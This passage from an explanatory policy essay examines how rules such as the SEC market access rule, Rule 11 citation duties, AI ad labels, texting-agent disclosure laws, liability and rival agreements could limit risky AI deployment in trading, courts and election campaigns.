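Naked access was also faster, so a broker that added checks on its own could have lost customers to one that didn't. The rule barred every broker from skipping the checks, though brokers can still compete to make them faster. The SEC expected a single standard across all markets to leave less room for regulatory arbitrage, in which firms move their business to wherever the rules are loosest.

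There is little evidence on how many accidents the rule has prevented, partly because blocked orders leave no public trace. It didn't prevent Knight Capital's losses, which happened about a year after brokers had to start complying. But the SEC penalised Knight under this rule for lacking such checks, which suggests the problem was poor compliance more than the rule's design.

Brokers that set loose limits can gain speed or business. Rivals can't see those limits, but examiners can, because brokers must keep written records of their checks. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists failings its examiners have found. Some firms set unreasonably high limits or exempted certain types of order, and others relied on a vendor's tool without understanding how it worked. FINRA doesn't report how common these failings are.

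The rule also puts a check between any AI trading agent and a US exchange, whoever owns the agent. The check should stop an agent that suddenly places enormous orders, but it probably won't stop one that makes poor trades of ordinary size. A campaign could use a similar filter to block any text that gives a voting date not on an approved list. No examiner inspects campaigns' software, though, so voters would have to trust the campaign to keep the filter on.

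### Lawyers who must vouch for their filings

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes whoever signs a court filing responsible for it. By signing, a lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it. A judge can penalise the signer even if the client wins. Penalties that apply even to winners do the most to discourage contestants who are behind.

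Under Rule 11, an opponent who finds a problem must give the signer 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing before asking the court for a penalty. A lawyer who skipped the check could use that time to remove the invented cases, and might lose little except some credibility. A judge who finds the cases first doesn't have to give the lawyer that time.

Some courts now require more specific promises. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. Lawyers already had a duty not to cite invented cases, so the new wording may matter most to people who don't know that AI can invent cases, many of whom have no lawyer. It may do less to change what a lawyer does who knows the risk but is short of time, because signing the statement takes seconds and checking 20 citations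 takes hours.

Another proposal, the Hyperlink Rule, would make lawyers check their citations by requiring them to link each one to the case itself. An invented case would then be hard to file and easy for a judge or opponent to spot. But a link wouldn't reveal that a lawyer had misdescribed a real case, which is becoming the more common problem.

Nobody knows how well these measures work. In Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), the law lecturer Oliver Roberts says that the federal courts have no central record of penalties for AI errors. He wants Congress to require yearly figures, as it already does for some penalties in bankruptcy cases. If Florida's rule works, hallucinations in its courts should fall faster than in similar states without such a rule. A fall in Florida would prove little by itself, since hallucinations seem to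 be falling across the country.

### Labels on AI-generated ads

Most US states with rules on AI in elections require labels. Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026) cites a June count of 31 states with laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic fakes of a person's face or voice. Twenty-eight of them require disclosure. Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibit some deepfakes even if they carry a label.

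By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 political ads made at least partly with AI, on which sponsors had spent more than $137 million. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that only 27% of these ads disclosed the use of AI.

The other 73% didn't necessarily break the law, since some ran in states that don't require a label. The count also includes ads that merely replace stock footage, such as a handshake (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026). Most state laws cover only ads that show a candidate doing or saying something that never happened, and many apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election (FiftyPlusOne, *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 2026).

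Still, labels seem to have become rarer as more of these laws took effect. By September 4, 60 days before the election, the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 164 ads, about 51 of them labelled. By October 11 it had counted 220, about 59 of them labelled. Only eight or nine of the 56 ads added in between had labels, though some of those 56 may have first run before September. The true share of ads with labels is probably even lower, because the project finds some ads by searching for AI disclaimers and so is more likely to miss ads without them.

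Campaigns have a competitive reason to leave AI labels off their ads. FiftyPlusOne describes a study by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants that added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. Viewers trusted videos with a disclaimer less and were less receptive to their message. A campaign that labels its ads while its opponent doesn't is therefore at a disadvantage, as it would be if it alone gave up an agent. If both label their ads, the disadvantages may roughly cancel out.

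Opponents are well placed to notice a missing AI label, since they know what their own candidate has said and done. *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* (Goldin, 2026) describes an ad for Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York. It showed AI-generated versions of his opponent, Kathy Hochul, and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but didn't mention AI, although state law requires campaigns to disclose it. The state Democratic Party filed a complaint in August. A penalty after election day can't reverse any votes the ad won, so it deters only campaigns that expect it. Some disclosure laws have hardly been used. Oregon's took effect before the 2024 election but wasn't tested until 2026 (OPB, 2026).

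### Laws on texting agents

A texting agent is harder to police than an ad because each conversation is private and the opponent may never see it. NPR reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, but North Dakota's law appears not to cover agents that only send texts. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) applies only when AI impersonates a human "visually or audibly", and it exempts content that uses AI solely to generate text.

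California's main law on bots, the Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, covers attempts to influence a vote. It applies only if the bot's user intends to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of its messages. A campaign whose agent accidentally gives out the wrong polling date wouldn't break the law. A bill to widen the disclosure requirement stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025).

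Even a perfectly enforced label wouldn't make an agent more accurate. It might lead voters to check what the agent tells them, and would help reporters and opponents find agents to question. A public register would help more if it listed each campaign's vendor, launch date and test results. Researchers could also see whether campaigns in close races test less.

### Making users pay for harm to others

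Liability makes the user pay for harm to people outside the contest. Suppose each failure in the tied contest does $100,000 of harm to voters and the campaign must compensate them in full. With a 10% failure rate, that adds $10,000 to the expected cost of deploying. Each campaign still gains $9,000 by deploying, whatever the other does, and takes $39,000 from its rival. Both therefore deploy, and each can expect $470,000 instead of the $500,000 it could expect if neither deployed. Because liability doesn't cover the rival's loss, it stops them only if a failure does more than $190,000 of harm to voters.

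Liability can still lengthen testing. The earlier race between two teams ended with three weeks of testing and a 14% failure rate. If the team using the agent also had to pay damages worth half the value of winning for each failure, testing would last five weeks and the failure rate would be 10%. With damages equal to the full value of winning, testing would last six weeks and the failure rate would be 8%.

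In practice, a voter would struggle to win such a case, because they would have to learn that the agent misled them, prove that this was why they didn't vote, and put a dollar value on the lost vote. State deepfake laws are more useful to candidates. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that in most states with these laws, a candidate shown in a deepfake can sue to have the ad taken down. This protects the rival harmed by the ad, who is also the person most likely to notice it.

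Liability is less of a deterrent to users who have too little money to pay a judgment. A campaign committee may have spent everything by election day, so it might never pay a large one. The state could require insurance before a campaign deploys an agent. To cover the $100,000 harm, an insurer would need to charge a premium of at least $10,000 for an agent that fails 10% of the time, but only $2,000 for one that fails 2% of the time. The campaign would then have $8,000 to gain from testing, even if it expected to have no money left by the time anyone sued.

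This works only if the insurer can tell the two agents apart. If it charges everyone the same, a campaign saves nothing by testing and no longer has to fear the damages. A campaign could also hide known faults to get a lower price, although an insurer that discovered this later might refuse to pay. If many campaigns use agents that share a model, a single fault could produce claims from a hundred of them in the same week. There appears to be no public evidence that insurance has made campaigns or law firms test their agents more.

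### Agreements between rivals

Rivals can also set limits by agreement. In the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren wanted to keep outside groups' ads off the air. They agreed that if such an ad helped one of them, that candidate would give half the ad's cost to a charity chosen by the other, and outside groups mostly stayed away.

The agreement suited advertising because both sides could see a breach and estimate what it had cost. Two campaigns could make a similar promise not to use texting agents until each agent had passed an agreed test, but neither could easily tell whether the other had started early. They could send their test results to someone both trust, such as a retired judge. A candidate falling behind in October might break the agreement anyway, since they may never face the same opponent again.

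An agreement between competitors to hold back a product could also break antitrust law, which is why cigarette makers asked for an exemption before they would give up their commercials together. Firms that want a common limit therefore have a reason to ask the government to impose one.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President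 Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves.

The request alone doesn't show who is right, because a developer that wanted to slow down but feared losing ground would ask for a common limit, and so would a leader that wanted to hold back its challengers. The specific rules requested are better evidence. A waiting period would first restrict whoever has the strongest model, which would often be Anthropic itself. Compulsory assessments fit Sacks's charge better because they take up a larger share of a small developer's budget.

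### Do such rules favour those already ahead?

In the model, a ban favors the stronger candidate because it takes away everything an underdog gains from the agent. Sitting legislators write election law and usually have an advantage over their challengers, so they have a reason to prohibit tools that help underdogs. Support from both parties doesn't remove this worry, because the legislators voting in either party are incumbents. North Dakota's law, for example, passed by 90 votes to 0 in one chamber and 46 to 0 in the other.

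Requiring tests reduces the underdog's chance of winning less than banning agents would, which is an argument for tests. The underdog still loses some of its chance, but part of that loss is an advantage it would have gained by exposing voters to an agent that fails one time in ten.

Testing can also cost too much for a poorly funded challenger. Ruling out a failure rate above 2% with 95% confidence takes 149 trials without a failure, and those trials cost the same whether a campaign has $50,000 or $5 million. A vendor could instead test its agent once and spread the cost over all its clients. Each campaign would then only have to check the material it gave the agent, such as polling dates.

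People without lawyers could lose even more from a badly designed rule. If a court banned AI-written filings, some would have no help writing one. A duty to confirm that each cited case exists is much lighter, especially now that a free search can do it. Courts could build that search into their filing systems to warn people before they submit an invented case.

Free speech protections are the most serious legal obstacle to rules on election agents. US courts have overturned deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because the laws didn't exempt satire, according to the Wiley Rein alert. Broad bans on false political content could face the same challenge, and officials who decide what is false could use that power against their opponents. A rule that covers only when, where and how to vote would leave much less to an official's judgement. A campaign could still send any opinion, but would first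 have to show that its agent gives the right polling date.
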